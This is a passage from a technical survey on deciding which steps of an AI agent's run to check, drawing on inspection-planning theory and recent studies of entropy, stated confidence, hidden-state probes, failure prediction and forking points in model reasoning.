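In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to a program's own computations. Metareasoning means deciding which computations to perform, taking into account the time each one takes. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two cases in which a program should not compute further: when the time used outweighs the gain, and when the computation cannot make a difference.

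Analysing a chess move is no use to a program when that move is the only legal one. Analysis is also almost no use when two moves are equally good, even though the program's uncertainty about which to play is then at its highest. The same is true when an agent chooses between two search queries that would both find the answer. An uncertainty signal may flag the choice, but sampling the step ten more times would not improve the run.

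### Inspection on a production line

Industrial engineers had worked on a closely related problem since the 1960s. A product passes through several manufacturing stages, each of which can introduce defects, and the factory has to decide where to inspect. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, let both the inspection locations and the share of items inspected vary. They proved that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme point. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, explains that this means the factory should inspect every item or none at each possible inspection point.

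This is because costs in these models rise in proportion to the number of items, and inspectors can't tell the items apart before inspecting them. If inspecting the first item saves more than it costs, so does inspecting the last. White's *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* reaches the same conclusion for batches in which inspectors replace any defective items they find. *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* extends it to networks of stages, under certain assumptions about costs.

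The result is a reason not to check an agent's steps at random at a fixed rate. When steps are chosen at random, either all of them are worth checking or none are. In the 20-step example with harmful checks, two random checks slightly lowered the success rate. Agent steps do carry signals that distinguish them, so the all-or-nothing result applies separately to each group of steps with the same error probability and stakes. This produces a threshold above which every step is worth checking and below which none are. A limited budget raises the threshold, as a higher cost per check would.

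Trippi also found that somewhat misplacing inspections raised total costs relatively little. In the 20-step run, however, moving two harmless checks from the critical steps to ordinary ones cuts success from 86% to 67%. Part of the difference is probably that Trippi's inspectors look for every kind of defect that could have arisen since the previous inspection, whereas a check that examines only the agent's current step misses earlier errors. A late inspection can therefore still find early defects in Trippi's case.

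Late inspection has limits in factories too. Trippi gives the example of a defect that is easy to test for before the product's outer casing goes on and impossible to test for afterwards. In an agent's run, the corresponding point is an irreversible action.

These early models mostly assumed that inspectors never made mistakes. Eppen and Hurst dropped that assumption in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974). They found that the best policy at each stage usually still had a single threshold, with inspection worthwhile on one side and not on the other, but that this was not always true. A single threshold is therefore a reasonable default for imperfect checks, but it may not be optimal.

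### Errors that share a cause

Agents' errors cluster, but the 20-step example and the factory models treat them as independent. Rahman and colleagues found an error rate of 3.0% after a correct software step and 40.4% after a wrong one. With a break-even rate of 2.4%, the first would barely justify a check, while the second would easily justify one. Using a single error rate for each kind of step hides this difference. It also undervalues catching a first mistake, which may prevent several more.

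Dependence does more damage when the verifier shares the agent's errors. A verifier that runs on the same model as the agent may misread an instruction in the same way and approve the resulting step. Suppose this happens for half of the errors at the two critical steps, so that the check repairs 40% of them instead of 80%. If checks never overturn correct steps, checking both critical steps would then raise success to 76% instead of 86%. If checks also overturn 2% of correct steps, the break-even error rate at those steps doubles to 4.8%. A repair rate measured only on errors that the agent and verifier do not share would not show this drop in performance.

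A faulty tool can also cause both the agent and the check to fail. In Anand and Singh's model, a cheap test loses most of its ability to catch errors when the tool it runs on degrades, and the system has only indirect signs of the degradation. With one set of invented parameters, the cheap test was the best choice until the estimated probability of degradation reached about 35%. Beyond that, a robust check costing over four times as much was better. In their simulations, watching for degradation brought no gain when the signs were uninformative or, consistent with Howard's principle, when the same check was best whether or not the tool had degraded.

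### Error rates that nobody knows

White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* assumes that each manufacturing stage produces defects at a known rate, which a factory can estimate from thousands of near-identical items. An agent may take a particular step only once, in a situation that no earlier run matched exactly, so the step's probability of error, p, has to be estimated from a signal.

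In their theory, Park and colleagues assume that the agent's probabilities are accurate, so an action it gives a probability of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time. Their proof that low entropy guarantees a low risk of error holds only under this assumption. Confidently wrong steps violate it, and Park and colleagues list them among the failures that their trigger misses.

A small mistake in estimating how often a step is wrong can reverse the decision about whether to check it. When checks can do harm, an ordinary step that is wrong 0.5% of the time should go unchecked, but one that is wrong 3% of the time should be checked. Telling these rates apart requires observing hundreds of steps of the same kind, and the rates may change when the model is replaced.

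When the rates are unknown, random checks have a purpose that the factory theorem leaves out. If an agent's operators check only flagged steps, they never learn how often the unflagged ones are wrong. Checking a small random share of the unflagged steps may not fix enough errors to justify the effort on its own, but it provides the data needed to set the threshold.

### Checks that change each other's value

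The rule values each check on its own, as if the agent would act immediately afterwards and no other check existed. Anand and Singh prove that this is exactly right in their model if a check affects neither future errors nor future signals. Checks on agents usually affect both, because repairing a step changes what the agent does next.

One check can raise the value of another, even when errors are independent. In the 20-step run, the first harmless check on a critical step adds 9.3 percentage points, and the second adds 10.6. The second adds more because the first has made the run less likely to fail elsewhere. For the same reason, a check adds little to a run that will probably fail whatever happens at the checked step.

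The effect is much stronger when errors occur together, as with the agent that calculates a refund wrongly and also sends it to the wrong customer. Suppose that in 15% of the 20-step runs, the agent opens the wrong order and gets both critical steps wrong, and in the rest it gets both right. The run then succeeds 78% of the time without checks. A harmless check on either step alone adds nothing, because the other error still ruins the run. Checking both steps raises success to 86% if each check independently repairs 80% of errors. A system that evaluates each check separately would perform neither, because each appears to add nothing.

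AMV-Guard, a program by Wang, Wang and colleagues, decides whether an agent should verify its memories before acting. It first looks for a single check worth its cost. If it finds none, it can look for a check that would become worthwhile if followed by another. With this second search, it matched every reported result of a planner that considered all possible sequences of checks using the same information, on a set of simulated tool-use tasks. Looking two checks ahead therefore seems to have been enough for those tasks, though it could still miss a problem that takes three checks to resolve.

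Checks can also substitute for one another, in which case valuing each one separately overstates its worth. In Anand and Singh's model, a later check may catch an error that an earlier one missed. When each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error and nothing catches errors, 93% of chains contain an error after 25 steps. If every step also has a 20% chance of catching an inherited error, the share of chains containing an error settles at about 36%. With a 60% chance, it settles at about 16%. Removing one check from such a chain does limited damage because later checks can still catch the same error.

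When one check covers all the work since the previous check, the question becomes how far apart to space them. Suppose a failed check sends the agent back to the last point that passed. Frequent checks cost more, but with infrequent ones the agent has to redo more work after each error. If each step fails with a small probability p, a check costs as much as c steps, and the agent checks after every k steps, the extra cost per step is roughly

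c/k + pk

The first term is the work spent on checking, and the second is the work spent on repeating steps. Their sum is smallest when k = √(c/p). If the error rate is 1% and a check takes as much work as one step, the agent should check about every ten steps.

Zhao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the best interval between checks in their model of agent costs. In experiments with GPT-6 Astra, they correctly forecast the cheapest interval at every price of checking they tried. A program did the checking in those experiments, so the result may not hold for verifiers that make mistakes. Checking at regular intervals also suits only runs where the agent can undo its work and no signal separates risky steps from safe ones.

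## Uncertainty signals read from the agent

Estimating how likely a step is to be wrong takes the least extra work when the estimate comes from the agent itself. It can be based on the probabilities the agent assigns to its words, its stated confidence, the consistency of its choices or its internal activations. Some studies test whether these signals predict that the whole run will fail, and others test whether they detect that the current step is wrong. Results from one kind of test can't stand in for the other, because an agent can take many sensible steps in a run that eventually fails, and a run with a mistake can still succeed. A prediction of failure may justify abandoning a run, but deciding which steps to check requires information about the individual steps.

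### Token probabilities

The usual entropy score for a step is the mean of its token entropies. Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the n tokens that the agent actually wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier text))

A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens were, on average, as improbable as picks from four equally likely options.

Averaging entropy over a step's tokens can hide high uncertainty in the one token that matters. Suppose an agent writes a 40-token command to send a message. The recipient's name is one token with an entropy of 2 bits, and every other token has 0.05 bits, so the mean is 0.10 bits. A loosely worded paragraph of reasoning in which every token has 0.3 bits would look three times as uncertain. Scoring each step by its largest token entropy reverses the order, with 2 bits for the command and 0.3 for the paragraph. However, the maximum is biased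 toward long steps, which have more chances to contain an uncertain token.

These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But entropy requires the whole probability distribution at each position, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested only models with open weights for this reason. Entropy is also high when nothing is wrong but there are several good ways to word a sentence, continue a search or proceed with the run.

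### Stated confidence

An agent can state its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds a few tokens per step, or one extra model call if the system asks separately. A related score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own output is correct. Computing it requires another pass through the model and access to token probabilities.

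In the main experiments of Li, Yu and colleagues, agents rated how likely a step was to bring back valuable information, so a well-chosen search deserved a high rating even in a run that later failed. Two other versions asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the correct answer. All three ratings predicted failure poorly early in the run and well at the end, though this comparison covered only one model on two sets of questions.

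Agents also overestimate their chances of success. Their mean stated confidence was 77% halfway through their runs and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. These numbers are too badly calibrated to use as estimates of p in the cost rule.

### Disagreement among sampled actions

Another approach is to ask the agent for the next step several times from the same context and measure how much the answers vary. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had web agents state an intention, an action and the change they expected on the page. They grouped answers with the same meaning and computed six measures of variation. This works on closed models, but every step requires several queries. Grouping removes differences in wording, but answers can still vary when more than one step would work, such as searching by name or by date.

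Pan and colleagues tested these disagreement measures on 2,183 runs by five models. A classifier using them had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for stated confidence averaged over the run so far. A classifier using simple counts from the log, such as repeated actions, loops and error messages, did better than the disagreement measures in eight of ten comparisons and needed no extra queries.

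In these tests, a language model marked the first critical error that the agent never corrected, and Pan and colleagues counted every step from that point as failing. Flagging a loop that begins 20 steps after the error therefore counts as a correct detection. Such a detection is useful for stopping a failing run, but it comes too late to catch the mistake.

### Probes of hidden states

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its next token. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each action to predict whether the run would fail. Such a probe takes very little computation to run, but building one requires open weights, serving software that can export activations, and labelled runs from the same model.

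A probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with failure, including the kind of task. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) used the activations of two open models to identify the code repository almost perfectly, along with the length of the run so far. Probes can also be trained to locate an error, but one design in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) works only on finished reasoning because it scores every step using the activations of the final step as well.

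### Confidence over the course of a search

*Last Step Matters* is the most detailed account of when these signals become informative. Li, Yu and colleagues tested five models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on hard research questions that take long web searches to answer. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. Agents could search and open pages, with up to 80 tool calls, and made eight attempts at each question. For runs of at least 11 steps, the researchers measured at every tenth of the run how well each signal predicted a wrong final answer.

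Stated confidence in the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through the run, no signal exceeded 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined stated confidence with four token-probability scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

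The table gives the AUROC of each model's stated confidence. The researchers also ran three of these models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

| Task and model | 20% of run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Deep research, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Deep research, GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
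| Deep research, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Deep research, Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Command line, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Command line, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Command line, GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early signal in deep research to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then for both together, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. The low confidence was reasonable for the searches it dropped, but the combined search led to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 95%.

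A search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The true figures are higher, since this method missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found. Just before the last switch, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome (correlations below 0.15). Five steps later, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. The same pattern appeared among easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. However, steps after the last switch are closer to the answer, so the correlation might have risen because the evidence was clearer by then.

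The next experiment compared acting on the agent's confidence during a run with acting on it afterwards. Under AUQ, an existing method, the agent stops to reflect whenever its confidence falls below 80%. Under BrowseConf-Neg, it finishes the run and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, up to a limit of ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, retrying after completion was more accurate for both models on all three benchmarks, and each further retry helped.

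This favours late retries for web research, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because one method adds reflection to a run while the other gives the agent a fresh start. Retrying is safe here only because searching and reading have no side effects.

### Stronger early signals

The command-line results are better, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that commands that create or change files commit the agent to a path, so its early confidence is about work it will keep. Consistent with this, the agent switched paths less often, about twice per run. A second model reading the run can also find warning signs that the agent's own confidence does not reflect. When GLM-5.1 checked GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches, its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence.

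*TRACER* (2026) combines signals from each step of a dialogue between an agent and a user. It gave earlier warnings than the other uncertainty scores for every model and subject area tested. The test measured when the score first crossed a threshold in failed runs, so it doesn't show how many successful runs would also have set off alarms.

The strongest early results come from Ruan and colleagues, who trained probes on three small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models played a crafting game and shopped in a simulated store. After one round of the crafting game, the best probe predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86. In the store, the AUROC of the probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. Scores based on the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance in the first round. Stopping runs that the probes predicted would fail saved 25%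 to 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and the environment, with thresholds meant to let 90% of successful runs finish.

These probes may mostly detect which tasks are hard. Ruan and colleagues trained and tested them on separate tasks, but still calculated AUROC mostly from pairs of runs on different tasks. The crafting game had 100 tasks with eight runs each, so at most 1% of the pairs behind the first-round figure are two attempts at the same task. This hardly matters for saving tokens, since giving up on hopeless tasks saves them too.

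Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much task difficulty contributes to such figures. Suppose an agent solves one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that knows only these success rates, and never looks at a run, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Among attempts at the same task its AUROC is exactly 0.5. In general,

A(pooled) = w × A(same task) + (1 − w) × A(different tasks)

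where w is the share of pairs that compare attempts at the same task by the same model. In the large collections of agent runs that they examined, w was below 0.07%.

Early prediction of failure nearly disappeared when the comparison was limited to attempts at the same task. Two published monitoring systems had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance, after one step, and hidden-state probes averaged 0.51. With older Llama models, a predictor based on the agent's behaviour reached 0.60 after ten turns and 0.65 after twenty. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, it was still at chance after twenty. Across 17 models in another collection, failures were harder to predict for more capable agents. In the more favourable of two collections, stopping runs early would have increased the number of tasks solved only with a same-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

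This is strong evidence against taking pooled figures at face value, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested behaviour and hidden states, not stated confidence or token entropy. The command-line figures also pool different tasks, and nobody has yet shown how much of their early signal would remain under the same comparison.

### Detecting a wrong step

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the entropy of a single step could identify it as wrong. The agents, built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, answered questions by searching the web. A larger model compared failed runs with successful runs on the same question and marked the wrong steps. For the 8B agent, mean token entropy separated wrong from correct steps with an AUROC of 0.62 for intermediate steps and 0.72 for answer steps. Correct intermediate steps often had high entropy because the agent was exploring.

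For answer steps, detecting an error is almost the same as predicting a failed run, because a wrong final answer is a failure. The relevant figure for catching errors earlier in the run is therefore the 0.62, which is weak. It is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers labeled every step of a successful run as correct, even mistakes the agent later repaired.

A weak trigger can still be useful if the response to it does little harm. When entropy was high, a larger model wrote advice for the agent based on mistakes in earlier runs. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 32.2% to 41.5% for the 8B agent and from 37.8% to 45.3% for the 32B agent. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the 8B agent answered 29.1% correctly without advice, 36.9% with advice triggered by entropy (128 seconds per question), and 38.8% with advice at every opportunity (330 seconds). When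 Claude Sonnet 4 decided when to advise, accuracy was 39.5%, but each question took 371 seconds. These comparisons didn't include advice at randomly chosen steps, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing which steps to advise on.

### Finding where a correction would help

Even a perfect detector of wrong steps would not give us r, the probability in the cost rule that a check leads to a repair. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, directly measured the effect of intervening. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents writing code for simulated apps, doing household tasks in a text game and shopping online. At every step except the last, they tried four kinds of help: reflection, feedback from a critic, an action written by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. They then let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative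 endings.

On the coding tasks, a classifier using 14 uncertainty scores identified failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 after the runs had finished. The scores that best identified failed runs differed from those that best showed where help would work. P(True) was among the weakest predictors of failure for one agent and worse than chance for the other, but it was the most consistent guide to where help would work. Its typical correlation with the benefit of help across the steps of a run was still only 0.15. The four kinds of help worked at different steps, so no single ranking of steps could suit all of them.

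Li, Duan and colleagues then trained a monitor to estimate the benefit of intervening at each step from all 14 uncertainty scores together. It improved on unassisted runs in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 percentage points, and beat the best of five existing uncertainty-based methods in 11 of them. In half of the settings, the monitor had to act during the run. The gains suggest that the scores together contain more useful information than any single score, provided that the monitor is trained on the effects of intervening. However, collecting the training data takes substantial resources and requires an environment that can return to any earlier step.

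### Setting the threshold

The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, such as checking whenever stated confidence is below 80%. In the deep-research runs, that rule caught 62% of failures at the halfway point, and 68% of the runs it flagged failed. Since 62% of all runs failed, this is little better than flagging runs at random. At the end of the run, 95% of flagged runs had failed, but the rule caught only 46% of failures. Raising the threshold to 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of flagged runs had failed. At those average rates, about a third of the answers that passed would still have been wrong.

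Fixed thresholds also transfer badly between models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues placed the entropy threshold for intermediate steps between 0.31 and 0.41 for Qwen3-8B, and between 0.88 and 1.38 for Qwen3-32B. A threshold suited to the smaller model would flag far too many of the larger model's steps.

A percentile threshold avoids this problem. If the threshold is the 90th percentile of entropy in earlier runs, about a tenth of steps will get a check, whatever the model's scale. This makes the amount of checking predictable, but the share of steps checked stays the same whether 1% or 20% of all steps are wrong.

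A relative threshold compares a step with the run so far, for example by flagging entropy more than two standard deviations above the mean of earlier steps. A step at 0.45 bits would trigger a check if earlier steps averaged 0.30 bits with a standard deviation of 0.05, but not if they averaged 0.60. This removes much of the effect of task difficulty, but it needs several steps to establish a baseline, and it misses runs in which the agent was confused from the start.

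Calibrating the threshold on held-out runs bases it on observed results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that turns entropy into a probability of error, and set the threshold at the entropy where that probability is one half. They repeated the fit on 1,000 resampled data sets to get a range of thresholds. The agent gets no advice when entropy is below this range and always gets advice when entropy is above it. Within the range, the chance of getting advice rises with entropy. One half is convenient, but the cost rule often gives a different probability. In the earlier 20-step run, a check was worthwhile at any error rate above 2.4%.

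Calibration can also limit harm to successful runs. Li, Duan and colleagues capped the share of successful runs that their monitor could interrupt, and a tight cap worked better than intervening more often. Ruan and colleagues set a threshold for each round and then checked the whole sequence, because a run has to pass every threshold. Two thresholds that each let through 98% of successful runs may together let through only 96%. They would need 299 successful test runs with no false stops to certify with 95% confidence that at least 99% of successful runs will not be stopped.

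A threshold can also go out of date once the system starts using it. In *ExpSeek*, advice raised the agent's entropy on intermediate steps and lowered it on answer steps, so thresholds fitted to unassisted runs no longer matched the system's runs. Recalibrating them would require runs recorded with the advice switched on.

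## Forking points in generated reasoning

High entropy at a given point means that a model could easily have written something else there, but not that the alternative would have changed the outcome. Researchers can test whether it would have by returning to the point, letting the model continue many times and comparing the results. A *forking point* is a position where a different continuation sharply changes the distribution of final outcomes. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test by restarting a coding agent from many points in its failed runs. Most research on forking points studies a model's reasoning about a single question, which is easier because there is no environment to restore.

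### Forking Paths Analysis

The idea of forking points comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), which gives the example of a model that has to name the current British head of state. If the model first writes "The current year is 2021", it names Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes "2024", it names King Charles. The year has already determined the name, so high confidence in the name is no evidence that the year was right.

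Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts from a single answer, the *base path*, which the model writes by always choosing the most probable token. At each position, the researchers take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten, and sample 30 continuations from each. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation. The outcome distribution at position t is then

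o(t) = Σ p(w) × o(t, w)

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position and o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers when the text continues with w.

Suppose the model gives "2021" a probability of 60% and "2024" a probability of 40%, and then names the monarch who matches the year it wrote 95% of the time. Before the model writes the year, its chance of answering "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%. Once it has written "2021", the chance rises to 95%. To detect such jumps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measure how far each o(t) is from the distribution at the start of the text. They fit straight lines to the resulting curve and use a Bayesian model to estimate where the curve shifts abruptly from one line to another.

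They applied this to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, mostly with about 30 questions each. The share of answers with at least one abrupt change was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for multiple-choice exam questions, about 30% for two sets of mathematics problems, and zero for tracking whether a coin was heads up. One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the base path named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer, and the model's final confidence in her was close to 100%.

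Many other changes would be less useful to a checker. In the last-letter task, the outcome often became certain only as the model wrote the answer, so checking at that point would only check the answer. In one mathematics problem, the outcome depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". One led mostly to $3,528 and the other to $504, both wrong, as the correct answer was 21.

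### Sampling noise and sharp forks

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of the outcome distribution. If a model had a 50% chance of reaching a given answer from every position in a 150-token text, estimates at neighbouring positions would still differ by more than 25 percentage points about 5% of the time. That would produce seven or eight false jumps. The original change-point model also found false breaks in flat curves, and Bigelow and colleagues had to adjust it by hand.

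Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the movement in the outcome distribution is noise. They used 100 multiple-choice exam questions and two models with eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason. At each position they sampled 200 continuations per likely token, and for two questions they sampled 1,000. Differences between repeated estimates shrank in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, almost exactly as sampling error would. Most of the apparent jumps disappeared, leaving long stretches where the distribution was flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp forks. Only 21 questions had a fork that moved at least 20% of the probability from some answers to others.

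This supports the idea that forks exist, but it also means that any single surprising token in the GPT-3.5 results, such as the bracket, is hard to trust without more samples.

Neighbouring positions can share samples because they mostly have the same outcome distribution. *Forking Fast* first looks for likely breaks in that distribution, then pools answers from nearby positions, but not across a break. This multiplied the effective sample size by 7.3 with 30 continuations at every token, but by only 1.6 with 100. The paper estimates an overall saving of about 15 times in stretches where the distribution is flat, but about four times if the method still has to locate forks accurately.

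Pooling helps least near large forks, where a checker would need it most. It gave no advantage near forks that moved more than 15% of the probability, and it was slightly worse than the raw data near forks above 20%. Testing only some tokens also saves samples, but the error near forks more than doubled when the gap between tested tokens grew from 4 to 16. The results may not carry over to larger models or open-ended answers, or to long runs, since no continuation exceeded about 1,500 tokens. An autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft of the paper under human direction.

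This method is too expensive to use as a trigger for most agents. The original analysis used about a million tokens for each base path, or $2 at GPT-3.5's prices. If the fifteenfold saving applied to that analysis, one short answer would still take more than 60,000 tokens to analyse.

### A cheaper definition based on entropy

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term *forking token* in a second sense, for any token whose entropy is among the highest 20%. Identifying these tokens requires no resampling. They had Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens of reasoning about problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. If these values use natural logarithms, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Words such as "wait",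 "however", "suppose" and "because" had high average entropy, while word endings and fragments of formulas had low entropy.

To test whether high-entropy tokens matter more, the researchers varied the *temperature* separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random. Lowering the temperature reduced scores much more at high-entropy tokens than at the others. Raising it worked far better at high-entropy tokens than at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense.

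This shows that randomness is more useful at uncertain tokens, but not that any of them is a fork in the causal sense. Temperature would have uneven effects even if no single token decided the answer. Doubling the temperature turns a 60/40 choice into 55/45, which hardly matters, but it turns a 99.9/0.1 choice into 97/3, which would put hundreds of errors into a text of 10,000 tokens. Lowering the temperature has almost no effect on tokens that are already nearly certain.

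The paper's best-known claims concern training. The reinforcement learning it studies updates a model's parameters according to its results on problems with checkable answers. Using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy for these updates raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's AIME scores by 8 to 11 points compared with using all tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about one point. These results don't show which tokens should be checked in a finished model's output.

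### Does high entropy mark a fork?

The two definitions are related mathematically. If the model writes a token that had probability p, the outcome distribution changes by

(1 − p) × (outcomes after this token − average outcomes after the alternatives)

A token with a probability of 95% can move at most 5% of the probability between answers. On a base path, where the model always writes its most probable token, a fork that moves 20% needs a token with a probability of 80% or less, so the entropy must be at least 0.72 bits. A sharp fork at a single token of a base path therefore requires high entropy, provided the continuations use the same sampling settings as the entropy calculation. When a model samples its tokens instead, it occasionally writes an improbable one. A token with a probability of 1% can move up to 99% of the probability between answers, even where the entropy is only 0.08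 bits.

The GPT-3.5 data, which come from base paths, seem to contradict the entropy requirement. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the estimated chance of an abrupt change at that token, and many of the strongest changes were at high-probability tokens. Noise may explain some of these cases. In others, the change may have built up over several tokens, or the change-point model may have placed it slightly too early or too late.

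A confidently wrong step, even a critical one, would not count as a fork under either definition, because its entropy is low and resampling rarely corrects it.

High entropy isn't sufficient for a fork either, since the alternatives may be synonyms or different ways of formatting the same answer. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", which has high entropy but almost no effect on the meaning. They propose a test that uses entropy only to choose candidates:

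1. Find the five positions in an answer with the highest entropy.
2. At each one, substitute each of the three most probable alternative tokens.
3. Sample ten continuations from each substitution.
4. Count the position as a fork if more than half of the continuations from any one substitution end in a different final answer.

This test takes 150 continuations per answer, while Forking Paths Analysis needs at least 30 per token. The test has no control, so it can raise false alarms. If the final answer has a 50% chance of changing whatever the model writes at that position, each substitution has a 38% chance of producing six or more different answers out of ten, and at least one of the three will do so 76% of the time. The test works better when the original answer is stable. With a 20% chance of a different answer, that 76% falls to about 2%. When Canale and Soulis replayed agent failures,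 they also replayed the original action as a control.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often high-entropy tokens belong to phrases that plan the reasoning. To find these phrases, they collected phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Every token in a kept phrase, such as "let's try a different approach", counted as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

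Entropy detects planning tokens with a recall above 50% but a precision below 10%. The precision is low partly because planning tokens are rare. These figures imply that they make up less than 6% of the text. Planning tokens are still at least 1.7 times as common among high-entropy tokens as in the text overall, so entropy is a real but weak signal. That may be good enough for decoding methods that use entropy to decide where to branch, because an unnecessary branch wastes only computation.

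The 10% figure is not the share of high-entropy tokens that are forks, because the researchers defined planning by how common a phrase is and did not test its effect on the answer. In the GPT-3.5 examples, "2021" and "Mia Sara" would not count as planning, although both determined the outcome.

### Resampling whole sentences

A synonym rarely changes the meaning of a whole sentence, so some researchers resample sentences instead of tokens. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, with an average length of 144 sentences. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that replaced it. They discarded replacements with a similar meaning and compared the final answers:

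importance = D_KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier idea had the most influence on the answer. Calculations had less, though they were the most common kind of sentence. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, makes calculations look most important. But a calculation may be the predictable result of a plan the model made much earlier, and in that case resampling the calculation has little effect on the answer.

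In one problem, the model was asked to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Its chance of eventually giving the right answer, 19, fell between the sixth and twelfth sentences of its reasoning. In the thirteenth, the model switched to first converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply.

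The most influential sentence was therefore the one that rescued the solution. A fork shows only that a choice matters, so a trigger based on forks would also flag good decisions. The check has to distinguish these from bad ones, and a poor check could do more damage at a fork than elsewhere.

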